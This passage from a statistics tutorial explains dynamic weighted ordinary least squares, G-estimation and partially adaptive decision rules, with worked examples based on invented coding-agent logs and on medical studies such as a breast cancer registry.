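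The extra factor $\hat b(1-\hat b)$ is the same for all records with the same history, so it changes how much that history counts but not the balance between the two actions. Rich, Moodie and Stephens (2015), in *Influence Re-weighted G-Estimation*, also use weights that depend on the history, in their case to limit the effect of unusual records. They show that with a correct behaviour model, G-estimation stays consistent under any extra weights that depend only on the history. They predict from the history how strongly each record will affect the estimate and base the weights on that prediction, because weights that depended on a record's own outcome would not meet this condition.

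### From the last decision to the first

A single regression generally cannot estimate the effects of several decisions at once. Vansteelandt and Joffe give the example of dialysis patients who receive erythropoietin, a drug against anaemia. An early dose raises the patient's red blood cell level. A low level leads doctors to give more of the drug later, and is also more common in sicker patients. A regression that includes the cell level removes the part of the early dose's effect that works through that level. If the regression leaves the level out, the effect of the later dose is confounded.

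The solution is to define a separate blip for each decision. For decision $j$, with earlier actions $\bar a_{j-1}$, it is

$$\gamma_j(h_j,a_j)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y(\bar a_{j-1},a_j,\text{best})-Y(\bar a_{j-1},0,\text{best})\mid h_j\big],$$

where "best" means taking the best action at every later decision. Other fixed rules for later decisions are possible, and Vansteelandt and Joffe use the reference action throughout. The version with the best later actions serves to find the best policy, and dWOLS estimates it as follows, starting at the last decision with the logged outcome:

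1. Fit a behaviour model for the decision, for example a logistic regression of the action on the history.
2. Give each record the weight $|A_j-\hat b_j(H_j)|$.
3. Run the weighted regression and read off the blip from the coefficients of the terms that contain the action.
4. Find the action with the highest estimated blip for each record.
5. Add to each record's outcome the difference between the blip of this best action and the blip of the action in the log. The result is the pseudo-outcome, an estimate of how the record would have turned out with the best action from this decision on.
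6. Go back one decision and repeat the steps with the pseudo-outcome in place of the outcome.

An invented log of 2,000 coding tasks illustrates the procedure. An agent first decides by a coin flip whether to write a plan. After the agent's first attempt, the task is either on track or in trouble. Of the 1,000 tasks with a plan, 700 are on track, compared with 300 of the 1,000 without one. The agent then decides whether to ask a stronger model for help, which it does more often when the task is in trouble. The final score depends only on the task's state after the first attempt and on whether the agent asks for help.

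| State | Help | Tasks | Mean score | dWOLS weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | Yes | 250 | 90 | 0.75 |
| On track | No | 750 | 70 | 0.25 |
| In trouble | Yes | 750 | 50 | 0.25 |
| In trouble | No | 250 | 30 | 0.75 |

Help adds 20 points in either state. A single regression of the score on the plan, the state and the help would estimate the effect of planning as zero, because planning affects the score only through the state.

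The backward procedure begins with the decision whether to ask for help. Each row of the table has a total weight of 187.5, so the weighted mean score is (90 + 50)/2 = 70 with help and (70 + 30)/2 = 50 without it. The blip is 20, even if the treatment-free model leaves out the state. Asking for help is always the better action, so each of the 1,000 tasks done without help gets 20 extra points. The mean pseudo-outcome is then 90 for tasks on track and 50 for tasks in trouble.

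The behaviour model for the planning decision is the coin flip, so the analyst can simply compare mean pseudo-outcomes. These means are 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 with a plan and 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62 without one. Planning is therefore worth 16 points if the agent always asks for help afterwards.

Suppose both models for the last decision leave out the state. The weights no longer balance the state, and the mean score is 60 both with and without help. The estimated blip is therefore zero, and the pseudo-outcomes equal the logged scores, which average 66 with a plan and 54 without one. The estimated value of planning falls from 16 to 12, even though the first decision was a coin flip and the analyst knows its exact probability. In the log, tasks in trouble received help three times as often as other tasks, which hid part of the damage that planning prevents, and the pseudo-outcomes should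 have corrected for this.

Such an error can reverse the recommendation. If writing a plan also subtracted 14 points, its true effect would be +2, but the same mistake at the last decision would make the estimate −1.4.

### What has to be right

Each decision involves three models: the blip, the treatment-free model and the behaviour model. In *Generalized G-estimation and Model Selection*, Wallace, Moodie and Stephens (2017) state that the guarantee for G-estimation requires the blip and at least one of the other two models to be correct. The same holds for dWOLS. Because the pseudo-outcomes use the estimated blips of all later decisions, an analyst can count on the guarantee for an early decision only if these conditions also hold at every later one, though which of the other two models is correct can differ between decisions. If the blip leaves out a variable that changes the action's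 effect, the guarantee no longer applies as stated.

The treatment-free model is especially hard to get right for early decisions because it has to predict the outcome under the best later actions, so it contains the rule the analyst is looking for. Wallace, Moodie and Stephens (2016), in *Model assessment in dynamic treatment regimen estimation via double robustness*, give an example in which the outcome under the best decisions is a simple sum of three variables, yet the true treatment-free models include terms that apply only to patients who should receive the treatment. They have found that adding such terms, based on a rough guess of the rule, can improve the estimates dramatically. An analyst who uses a simple linear treatment-free model depends more on the behaviour model.

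The guarantee covers effects measured as differences in success rates, as in the tool log. Many analysts prefer to model the log-odds of success, because predicted rates then stay between 0 and 1. Vansteelandt and Joffe knew of no estimator on this scale for which a correct behaviour model alone would be enough. Jiang and colleagues later extended dWOLS to log-odds by adding a factor to the balancing condition, according to Ahmadi Nadi and Wallace. But the analyst has to estimate this factor by first fitting a model of the outcome.

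Ahmadi Nadi and Wallace test this extension on 10,000 simulated people, with one of the two supporting models correct at each of two decisions. The true blip is $-2+x$ at both decisions. The estimate for the last decision is close, at $-2.01+0.95x$, but the estimate for the first is $-0.84+0.19x$, which raises the threshold for acting from $x=2$ to $x=4.5$. This is a single run with poor overlap, since people with $x=3$ receive the first treatment with probability 0.999. Still, it shows that 10,000 records and one correct model at each decision do not guarantee a good first-stage rule.

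Other extensions cover survival times, doses and choices among several treatments. With more than two actions, the balancing condition requires each action's probability times its weight to be the same for all actions. The weights that Ahmadi Nadi and Wallace list for doses divide by the estimated probability density of the dose, so they no longer protect against small probabilities. Ahmadi Nadi and Wallace also note in their review that dWOLS has no version yet for success-or-failure outcomes with more than two actions, a combination that arises when a router chooses among three or more language models.

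### Using disagreement to test the models

Robins and colleagues' suggestion of comparing the estimates from many pairs of models carries over to blips. Wallace and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 on simulated data in which a single variable $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, is also the probability of treatment. The true treatment-free model is $1+x+e^x$ and the true blip is $1+x$. For one dataset of 1,000 people, G-estimation gave these values for the coefficient of $x$ in the blip, whose true value is 1:

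| Behaviour model | Treatment-free model with $e^x$ (right) | With $\log x$ | Linear in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (right) | 1.008 | 1.001 | 0.999 |
| $x^2$ | 0.972 | 0.930 | 0.953 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.996 | 1.226 | 1.266 |

The estimates vary least along the row and the column of the right models. Over 10,000 such datasets, the model with the least variation in the blip coefficients was the right one more than 98% of the time.

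Wallace and colleagues did much worse when they compared only the average treatment effect. They chose the right behaviour model about 60% of the time and the constant 0.5 the other 40%, because with the constant, the errors in the two blip coefficients largely cancelled in the average.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that the comparison may reveal an unrecorded variable. In their simulation, the estimates varied when every model omitted one variable. But the equation for G-estimation gives no general reason to expect this. If the behaviour model gives the correct probability of each action given the recorded history, the estimate is the same with every treatment-free model, even if an unrecorded variable confounds that estimate. The comparison therefore tests how well the models use the log, and cannot show that the log includes every confounder.

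Results are less clear with real data. Wallace and colleagues applied the method to 1,879 men with HIV to estimate when to start the drug zidovudine to maximise the count of CD4 immune cells after 12 months. For the second of two decisions, they fitted three behaviour models and four treatment-free models, and their estimates of the blip's constant term ranged from 5.0 to 27.8. Two treatment-free models that included the logarithm of the cell count each gave stable estimates, but one gave 24.9 to 27.8 and the other 17.9 to 20.6. The comparison could therefore rule out some models but not identify the best one, and the final estimates did not differ significantly from zero.

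### Near ties

The backward procedure has another problem, which arises even when the models are correct. The pseudo-outcome uses the estimated best action, which switches abruptly when the estimated blip changes sign. If an action has no true effect, its estimated blip $\hat\gamma$ will still be slightly positive or negative by chance. The pseudo-outcome then adds $\max(0,\hat\gamma)-A\hat\gamma$ to each record. The second term averages out over repeated logs, but the first is never negative, so the pseudo-outcomes are too high on average.

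In the coding log, suppose that help made no difference for tasks on track, and that the analyst estimated its effect there separately with a standard error of 2 points. The average of $\max(0,\hat\gamma)$ is about 0.4 standard errors, or 0.8 points. Tasks with a plan are on track 40 percentage points more often, so the estimated effect of planning is about 0.3 points too high. Four times as many records would halve both this bias and the standard errors, so their ratio would stay the same. Even in very large logs, the estimate does not follow a normal distribution, and ordinary confidence intervals can be wrong. Statisticians call this non-regularity.

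Ahmadi Nadi and Wallace describe a study by Simoneau and colleagues, who used a trial with more than 17,000 pairs of mothers and infants to examine how the timing of solid food in the first year affects body measurements at age six and a half. Such effects are probably tiny, so near ties are likely. The software also gave a warning, with a probability of about 0.10 at each decision, for the review's basic dWOLS example, which had 10,000 simulated people and all models right. The interval for one first-stage coefficient in that example ran from 0.80 to 0.98 and missed the true value of 1, though one miss among four intervals may be chance.

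The ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on many samples of $n$ records, drawn with replacement from the log. It does not solve the problem, because it treats the estimated blip as the truth, and the estimate is almost never exactly zero. The $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap draws only $m < n$ records each time. These smaller samples are noisier, so the estimated blip changes sign more often, much as it would across fresh logs if there were a true tie. The analyst then rescales the spread of the results to the full sample size. In theory, $m$ must grow without limit as $n$ grows, while $m/n$ shrinks to zero. Simoneau and colleagues choose $m$ according to how common near ties appear to be.

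### Machine-learned behaviour models

The treatment-free model is hard to get right, so it makes sense to put more effort into the behaviour model. Trenou, Mésidor and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding*, replaced the usual logistic regression in dWOLS with machine-learning methods. They simulated two decisions with 300 or 1,000 people and repeated each scenario 1,000 times. For cross-fitting, they split the data into two halves, and they kept the treatment-free model linear.

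The table shows root-mean-square errors for the constant term of the last blip in samples of 300 people. "Simple" means linear formulas generate both treatment and outcome, and "curved" means the formulas also contain squared terms. SuperLearner combines several algorithms. Robust Q-learning, a competing method, uses machine learning for both models but requires the behaviour model to be correct.

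| Method | Simple | Curved | Curved, poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dWOLS, logistic regression | 0.16 | 0.26 | 1.66 |
| dWOLS, random forest | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| dWOLS, SuperLearner | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Robust Q-learning | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Machine learning did little harm when logistic regression was already adequate and helped a great deal when it was not. The choice of algorithm still mattered. In the curved scenario with good overlap, support vector machines gave a first-stage coefficient with a bias of 0.97, compared with −0.08 for logistic regression. Splitting the data into more than two parts did not improve the results. Trenou and colleagues recommend using SuperLearner routinely, at least to check the results of a simpler model.

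In a registry of 5,444 women with breast cancer, SuperLearner and logistic regression gave almost the same estimates of the effect of hormonal therapy on log survival time. For women with hormone-receptor-positive cancer and a body mass index below 25, the estimate was 0.162 with SuperLearner and 0.167 with logistic regression, and both intervals included zero. Trenou and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the logistic regression was roughly right.

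Confidence intervals are harder to get right than estimates. Cross-fitting adds a flaw to the ordinary bootstrap, because copies of the same record can land in both halves of the data. Trenou and colleagues therefore used the $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap, with samples averaging about 220 of the 300 people. They tested it with SuperLearner in the most complex scenario with poor overlap. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 93.0% and 91.5% of 200 runs for the two coefficients with little bias, but in only 61.5% and 81.5% for the other two, whose biases were 0.44 and 0.26. Resampling cannot remove this bias. If the treatment-free model is wrong, the bias shrinks only as fast as the behaviour model improves.

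## Decision rules that use only part of the recorded history

G-estimation and dWOLS need a blip that includes every variable that changes the action's effect, so the best rule they find depends on all of those variables. Many users want a simpler, partially adaptive rule, which uses only some of them. Simply leaving the others out of the blip can give wrong answers, even if the behaviour model and the treatment-free model are both right.

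### Reasons for a simpler rule

Some variables are in the log but unavailable when someone has to decide. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, describe a child-abuse hotline where call workers choose which reports to investigate. The agency records the calls, but its software cannot analyse speech in real time, so a risk score cannot use what the caller said. Other variables, such as race, are off limits to a new rule, but the analyst still has to adjust for race because it may have influenced the call workers' past decisions. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) adds easily manipulated variables to those a rule should not use.

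Simplicity is itself a reason to use only part of the recorded history. Talbot, Moodie and Diorio (2021), in *Double robust estimation of partially adaptive treatment strategies*, cite a diabetes study that adjusted for many patient characteristics but tailored treatment to only four: glycaemic control, body mass index, previous treatment and past hypoglycaemia. They also expect rules with fewer variables to need less data, though they have not tested this.

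In the tool log, difficulty could be a label that human graders added afterwards. The analyst has it, but the assistant does not have it when it chooses whether to call the tool.

Simpler rules usually perform worse. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) proves that the best rule with an extra variable outperforms the best rule without it. Suppose that we subtract 0.17 of a success for each tool call. The best rule that uses task difficulty calls the tool only on hard tasks, for a net gain of (0.30 − 0.17)/2 = 0.065 per task over never calling it. Without difficulty, the assistant must treat all tasks alike. Always calling the tool gains 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03 per task, which is 0.035 less than the rule that uses difficulty. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) makes the same trade-off between simplicity and performance for hepatitis C treatment, with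 rules that often use fewer than ten variables.

A variable can be left out of the rule and still be used in the analysis. Coston and colleagues report that analysts commonly discard forbidden or unavailable variables before fitting anything. In the tool log, discarding difficulty this way leads back to the raw comparison of 0.707 with 0.717, in which the tool looks harmful. Guessing difficulty from the retained variables doesn't help, because the guess adds no information to them.

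### The coarse blip

Split the history $H$ into the part $H^*$ that the rule may use and the omitted rest. The coarse blip is the full blip averaged over the omitted variables among records with the same retained ones:

$$\gamma^*(h^*)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(H)\mid H^*=h^*\big].$$

If the rule for calling the tool may use no information about the task, the coarse blip is (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20. Suppose instead that the rule may use prompt length, that half of the prompts are short, and that 80% of short prompts and 20% of long ones are easy tasks. If length matters only as a sign of difficulty, the coarse blip is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14 for short prompts and 0.26 for long ones. With a cost of 0.17 per call, the best rule calls the tool only on long prompts. It gains 0.045 per task, which recovers part of the gain lost because the difficulty labels are missing.

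The coarse blip depends on the mix of tasks. If 80% of next month's tasks are hard, the average effect of a call rises from 0.20 to 0.26, even though the effect on each kind of task stays the same. A coarse rule can therefore become outdated when the full rule would not.

### What a single constant effect measures

An analyst who wants a rule without difficulty might run G-estimation with one constant effect $\psi$ and keep difficulty in both supporting models. Those two models are then right, but the blip is not, so the term $b(1-b)(\gamma-\psi)$ from the previous section stays in the estimating equation. Setting its sum over easy and hard tasks to zero gives

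$$\psi=\frac{0.25\times0.10+0.09\times0.30}{0.25+0.09}=0.153.$$

The true average is 0.20. The equation weights each kind of task by $b(1-b)$, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for easy tasks and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for hard ones, so the easy tasks dominate. dWOLS also gives 0.153, and more data would make that estimate more precise without moving it toward 0.20. If each call has a cost of 0.17, an analyst who relies on this estimate would never call the tool and would lose the 0.03 per task that always calling would gain.

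*Does Regression Produce Representative Causal Rankings?* (2024) proves that linear regression with a constant effect uses the same weights. *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024) attributes them to the model's assumption that the effect does not vary. The weights matter only if both the effect and $b(1-b)$ vary with the omitted variable. If the assistant had called its tool on 10% of easy tasks and 90% of hard ones, the raw comparison would be badly confounded, but $b(1-b)$ would be 0.09 for both and the constant effect would be 0.20.

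*Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands* (2024) shows that a weighted average of effects with no negative weights is always the true average effect for some part of the population, and measures how large that part can be. For the figure of 0.153 in the tool log, it can be as large as 68% of the tasks, made up of all 1,000 easy ones and 360 of the hard ones. The constant effect is also more precise, with a standard error of 0.021 for 2,000 records, compared with 0.027 for the average of two separate effects. *Estimating Average Treatment Effects* (2017) recommends the weights $b(1-b)$ for this reason when effects hardly vary. But a decision that applies to all 2,000 tasks should be based on the average effect over all of them.

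### Why inverse weights are not enough

Van der Laan and Robins proposed a repair in 2003, which combines G-estimation with inverse-probability weights. Talbot and colleagues construct a dWOLS version of it. Each record gets the extra weight

$$\frac{P(A\mid H^*)}{P(A\mid H)},$$

the probability of its action given the retained variables, divided by the probability given the full history. In the tool log, with nothing retained, a call on an easy task gets 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and an unaided attempt at a hard task gets 0.3/0.1 = 3. In the reweighted log, the assistant calls its tool on 70% of the tasks at each level of difficulty. The two levels now count equally, and the constant effect is 0.20.

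But the denominator comes from the behaviour model. If this model leaves out difficulty and gives every task a probability of 0.7, all the extra weights become 1 and have no effect. The dWOLS version then gives 0.169, even if the treatment-free model is right. The estimator is not doubly robust, although it has both a behaviour model and an outcome model, because the outcome model's blip leaves out difficulty by design. Only the behaviour model can correct for that omission.

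*Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar method for trials in which a phone app randomly decides whether to send the user a message, perhaps hundreds of times. It estimates the effect of a message given a few chosen variables, such as the user's current stress, averaged over the rest of a long history. The estimator divides by the probability of the message. Because the analyst knows that probability, the estimator stays consistent even if the model of the outcome is wrong.

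### Estimating the full effects first

For logs without known probabilities, Talbot and colleagues go back to the definition of the coarse blip. It is an average of full blips, and standard dWOLS or G-estimation can estimate those with double robustness. The usual three conditions, with no unmeasured confounding given the full history, are enough to identify the full blip at the last decision and therefore its average. Their procedure works backwards from the last decision:

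1. Estimate the full blip, with an interaction between the action and every variable that changes its effect.
2. Construct a pseudo-outcome. At the last decision this is the logged outcome. At an earlier one, subtract the full blip of each later action in the log and add the coarse blip of the action that the coarse rule would choose there.
3. Fit the weighted regression again with the pseudo-outcome and all the interactions. This estimates the action's effect for each full history if later decisions follow the coarse rule. At the last decision the result is the same as in step 1.
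4. Average this effect over the omitted variables, given the retained ones.
5. Choose the action with the highest coarse blip for each retained history, and go back one decision.

The two new estimators differ only in step 4. "Integrate" estimates the distribution of the omitted variables for each value of the retained ones, then averages the effect over that distribution. When the variables have only a few categories, the distribution can be estimated by counting records. "CE", for conditional expectation, estimates the effect for every record and regresses these estimates on the retained variables. This avoids estimating a distribution, which is difficult when many variables are omitted, but the second regression must have the right form.

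In the tool log, the first step gives 0.10 for easy tasks and 0.30 for hard ones. CE assigns each value to 1,000 of the 2,000 records and fits a constant, which is 0.20. Leaving difficulty out of one of the two supporting models does not change this result.

### Tests with one decision

Talbot and colleagues simulated people with two yes-or-no traits, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each present in half of them. The treatment effect is $0.5-X_1+1.5X_2$, but the rule may use only $X_1$. The coarse blip is then $1.25-X_1$, so the best coarse rule is to treat everyone.

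The simulations covered three scenarios, with 1,000 replications at each sample size (100, 1,000 and 10,000). The analyst's behaviour and treatment-free models always omitted the product $X_1X_2$. This was correct for both models in the first scenario, but the true behaviour policy included the product in the second, and the true treatment-free model included it in the third. The table gives the relative bias in the coefficient of $X_1$ for samples of 10,000, and the share of people in the second scenario for whom each method found the best action.

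| Method | Both models right | Wrong behaviour model | Wrong treatment-free model | Best action found, wrong behaviour model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dWOLS | 9.1% | 26.8% | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| G-estimation | 9.1% | 30.1% | 9.1% | 74.8% |
| dWOLS with inverse weights | 0.1% | 6.0% | 0.1% | 100% |
| G-estimation with inverse weights | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Integrate and CE, all versions | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 100% |

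The standard methods were biased even when both supporting models were right, and the bias was about the same with 1,000 people as with 10,000. When the behaviour model was wrong, the bias also affected decisions. The true effect for people with $X_1=1$ is 0.25, but in the second scenario the estimates averaged about 0.02 with dWOLS and almost exactly zero with G-estimation. The rule therefore had close to a 50% chance of treating this half of the population. Each person wrongly left untreated lost 0.25 on average.

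The inverse-weighted methods kept a bias of 6% to 10% in that scenario, as expected from the argument about their weights. With 10,000 people, this bias was too small to reverse a decision. With 1,000 people, they found the best action for about 96% to 97% of people, compared with 99% for the new estimators. All the methods were about equally precise, with almost identical standard deviations. Talbot and colleagues favour CE with dWOLS because it is the simplest to carry out.

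### Rules that forget earlier decisions

With several decisions, a coarse rule may also ignore earlier actions, which causes a problem that Talbot and colleagues overlook in their derivation. Step 2 adds the coarse blip of the later action to each record, but that blip is an average over all records with the same retained variables, regardless of their earlier actions and history. The step is valid if the later rule retains the earlier action and history, or if these carry no further information about the later effect. Otherwise it can fail, even with perfect models.

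For example, suppose that in the coding log from the previous section, help now adds 20 points to tasks in trouble and takes 12 points from tasks on track, while the unaided scores stay at 30 and 70, respectively. The rule for help cannot use any variables. Half of the logged tasks are in each state, so the coarse blip of help is (20 − 12)/2 = 4 points, and the rule is to always ask for help. The procedure adds 4 points to every unaided score, which gives an average of 62 with a plan and 46 without one, so planning appears to be worth 16 points.

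But tasks with a plan are on track 70% of the time. For them, help is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 12 = −2.4 points on average, while for tasks without a plan it is worth 10.4. If the agent always asks for help, the true averages are 55.6 with a plan and 52.4 without one, so planning is worth only 3.2 points. The analyst could get this number by adding the full blip of the coarse rule's action in step 2 instead of the coarse blip.

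Even then, the backward procedure would not find the best policy. It would recommend a plan followed by help, which scores 55.6 points, when a plan without help scores 58. The coarse blip of 4 points holds for a log in which half of the tasks had no plan, but not once the agent always plans. Letting the rule for help depend on whether there was a plan solves both problems here. Boruvka and colleagues point out in their own setting that an effect averaged over earlier actions depends on how the behaviour policy chose those actions. They advise researchers to report the distribution of those actions along with the estimate.

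Talbot and colleagues also ran a simulation with two decisions, in which the second rule ignores the first action. They found only small biases with the new methods, so the damage depends on the case. With the wrong behaviour model and 10,000 people, the four coefficients had these relative biases:

| Method | First decision, constant | First decision, slope | Second decision, constant | Second decision, slope |
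|---|---|---|---|---|
| dWOLS | 16.9% | 23.5% | 5.4% | 29.3% |
| dWOLS with inverse weights | −3.7% | 3.5% | −3.7% | 3.7% |
| CE dWOLS | −1.8% | 1.4% | −2.3% | 1.5% |

The remaining bias of the new methods, which Talbot and colleagues call negligible, is too large to be simulation noise and hardly shrinks between 1,000 and 10,000 people. A likely cause is that the treatment-free model, which counts as correct in this scenario, is slightly wrong. Under the outcome formula, the true treatment-free part at the second decision depends on a product of two traits, but the analyst's model has no product terms.

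Finding the best rule was much harder than with one decision. The best action is hard to identify when the true coarse effect is near zero, and it is about 0.02 for half of the cases at the second decision and about −0.05 for half at the first. With both models correct, CE dWOLS found the best rule for 61% of people in samples of 100 and 80% in samples of 10,000. For standard dWOLS, the share fell from 56% to 39% as the samples grew, because larger samples reduced the noise in the estimates but not their bias. With the wrong behaviour model and 10,000 people, the shares were 50% for the standard methods, 61% to 65% with inverse weights and 80% to 82% for the new estimators. The average loss from a wrong choice was about 0.13, an eighth of the standard deviation of the outcome's random variation.

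Near ties also make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, so Talbot and colleagues tested the $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap with CE dWOLS on 1,000 datasets of 300 people each. When both models were correct, its 95% intervals contained the true coefficients 95.2% to 95.7% of the time.

### Hormonal therapy for breast cancer

Talbot and colleagues applied their method to the Québec breast cancer registry that Trenou and colleagues later reanalysed. Of its 5,444 women, 3,644 received hormonal therapy, which doctors normally prescribe if the tumour has oestrogen or progesterone receptors. The coarse rule uses oestrogen receptors and body mass index (BMI) but not progesterone receptors, although progesterone receptors probably change the therapy's effect too. Some specialists doubt that the progesterone test is worth its cost, because only about 3% of breast cancers have progesterone receptors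 without oestrogen receptors.

The table shows the estimated effect of the therapy on log survival time, with 95% intervals. "Naive" means dWOLS with progesterone status left out of the blip.

| Oestrogen receptors | BMI | Naive dWOLS | CE dWOLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 25 | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.11) | −0.01 (−0.14 to 0.13) |
| Positive | 25 or more | 0.12 (−0.12 to 0.36) | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.34) |
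| Negative | Below 25 | −0.28 (−0.67 to 0.09) | −0.28 (−0.68 to 0.10) |
| Negative | 25 or more | −0.46 (−0.82 to −0.09) | −0.49 (−0.83 to −0.12) |

The correction changes no estimate by more than 0.03, far less than the width of any interval. Talbot and colleagues think this may be because tumours with only progesterone receptors are rare. That could explain the result for the oestrogen-negative women, nearly all of whom would also be progesterone-negative, but not for the other group, where at least 1,105 of 4,336 women had a negative or unknown progesterone result. In that group, the small change suggests that either the effect of the therapy or the weight $b(1-b)$ varied little with progesterone status.

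So in this registry the shortcut did little harm compared with the sampling error. The comparison cannot show that either column is right, because both analyses use the same behaviour model and recorded confounders, and any bias from those would appear in both. There are reasons to suspect such bias. The last row would mean that the therapy shortens survival by about 39% in heavier women without oestrogen receptors, but only 127 of the 1,108 oestrogen-negative women received it, and doctors presumably had particular reasons for treating them. The registry also had complete survival times for only 1,293 women, so the analysis fitted the outcome model to these women alone and reweighted them to represent the rest.

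The 2025 reanalysis did not support the apparent harm. Trenou and colleagues grouped women by whether they had either receptor and used a different survival model. For women with neither receptor and a BMI of 25 or more, they estimated −0.136 (interval −0.603 to 0.341) with logistic regression and −0.056 with SuperLearner. Because the groups and the survival model both changed, it is unclear which made the difference, but together they moved the estimate more than ten times as far as the correction for the omitted receptor did.

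### A simple rule still needs a detailed model

The new estimators move the difficult modelling to the first step, which needs a correct full blip. The analyst therefore has to model every interaction between the action and a confounder correctly, including those the final rule ignores. If the tool's effect depends on difficulty and the first-step blip leaves difficulty out, the estimate is again 0.153, and later averaging cannot recover the 0.20. *Estimating individualized treatment rules in longitudinal studies with covariate-driven observation times* develops a related weighted regression for patients with irregular visits. The method also requires a correct blip, and the paper calls its estimators only "partially" doubly robust.

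This weakens the argument that simpler rules need less data. A coarse rule with two variables may still require the analyst to estimate dozens of interactions in the first step.

The requirement can be relaxed for a single decision. Coston and colleagues predict the average outcome under an action from the retained variables alone. One of their methods, which resembles CE, fits an outcome model with the full history and regresses its predictions on the retained variables, so errors in that model pass into the result. Their preferred method adds the weighted doubly robust correction to each prediction before the same regression. If the behaviour model is right, the average of these corrected predictions is right for every full history, however badly the outcome model handles the interactions. In the tool log, a correct behaviour model gives the average effect of 0.20 even if the outcome model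 leaves out difficulty. Coston and colleagues show that the two models add an error that depends on the product of their individual errors, as in the bias formula for a single decision. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) extends this work from single predictions to prediction intervals.

In exchange, the analyst has to divide by estimated probabilities again, which dWOLS avoids.

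## From action effects to the value of a policy

Blips show which action is better after a given history, but someone deciding whether to adopt a policy usually wants to know its value. An analyst can estimate this value by adding estimated blips to the logged outcomes, or by extending the weighted doubly robust estimator to several decisions. If the log has overlap, the weighted estimator requires fewer correct models.

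### Correcting the logged outcomes

A logged outcome already includes the effect of the logged action. Subtracting that effect and adding the effect of the target policy's action gives, on average, the outcome under the target policy. In the tool log, the overall success rate is (990 + 430)/2,000 = 0.71. A policy of always calling the tool changes only the 600 tasks logged without a call, adding 0.10 for each of the 500 easy ones and 0.30 for each of the 100 hard ones. This adds 80 successes, or 0.04 per task across the log, so the policy's value is 0.71 + 0.04 = 0.75. A policy of never calling the tool removes 50 + 270 = 320 successes, or 0.16 per task, so its value is 0.55.

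This calculation uses the logged outcomes in place of the treatment-free model. The analyst may still need that model to estimate the blips.

With several decisions, the blip of each one has to assume that the target policy makes all later decisions:

$$\gamma_j^{\pi}(h_j,a_j)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y(\bar a_{j-1},a_j,\pi)-Y(\bar a_{j-1},0,\pi)\mid h_j\big].$$

For a target policy that does not randomise, the value is then

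$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[Y+\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big\{\gamma_j^{\pi}(H_j,\pi_j(H_j))-\gamma_j^{\pi}(H_j,A_j)\big\}\Big].$$

If the policy randomises, the first blip in the braces becomes an average over the policy's action probabilities. Lewis and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation*, prove this identity and credit it to a 2004 paper by Robins.

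The proof starts at the last decision. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the logged outcomes after history $h_K$ and action $a_K$ have mean $f_K(h_K)+\gamma_K(h_K,a_K)$. The correction replaces $\gamma_K(h_K,a_K)$ with the blip of the target policy's action, so the mean no longer depends on the logged action $a_K$. Given $h_K$, the corrected outcome therefore has the same mean as the outcome would have had if the target policy had made the last decision. The same argument then applies to the decision before it, with the corrected outcome in place of the logged one, and so on back to the first.

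The coding log from the previous section shows why the blips must assume that later decisions follow the target policy. Help adds 20 points to tasks in trouble and takes 12 points from tasks on track, and the logged scores average 56. Suppose the target policy always writes a plan and always asks for help. At the last decision, the correction subtracts 12 points from each of the 750 on-track tasks logged without help and adds 20 to each of the 250 in-trouble tasks logged without it, which lowers the average by 2 points to 54. Planning adds 3.2 points if help always follows, and half of the tasks had no plan, so the correction at the first decision raises the average by 1.6 points to 55.6, the true value of the policy.

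Planning would be worth 16 points if the agent never asked for help afterwards, and 8 points if it followed the best later rule, which is to ask only when in trouble. An analyst who estimated the 8 points while searching for the best policy and reused that estimate here would get 54 + 4 = 58.

The analyst can estimate the right blips by running dWOLS's backward procedure with the target's action in place of the best action. Near ties then cause no problem, because the target's action does not depend on the sign of an estimated blip.

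### The weighted estimator for several decisions

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the weighted doubly robust estimator by treating each step as a single decision whose outcome is the estimate from the next step. Let $\hat q_j(h,a)$ be the predicted final outcome after history $h$ and action $a$ if the target policy makes all later decisions, and let $\hat v_j(h)=\sum_a\pi_j(a\mid h)\,\hat q_j(h,a)$. Let $\rho_j$ be the importance weight at step $j$. Starting from $G_{K+1}=Y$, the analyst computes for each record

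$$G_j=\hat v_j(H_j)+\rho_j\big(G_{j+1}-\hat q_j(H_j,A_j)\big)$$

back to the first decision, and averages $G_1$ over the log. Jiang and Li's version also allows for a reward at every step and for discounting.

Suppose both models are right, and that on one coding task the agent wrote a plan, got on track, asked for help and scored 60. The behaviour policy asks for help on 25% of on-track tasks, so $\rho_2=4$. The mean score with help is 58, so $G_2=58+4(60-58)=66$. A coin flip decided whether the agent wrote a plan, so $\rho_1=2$ and $G_1=55.6+2(66-55.6)=76.4$. If the agent had not asked for help, $\rho_2$ would be zero, $G_2$ would be the prediction of 58, and $G_1$ would be 60.4. Plain weighting would give that record zero weight, even though it contains information about the state the plan led to.

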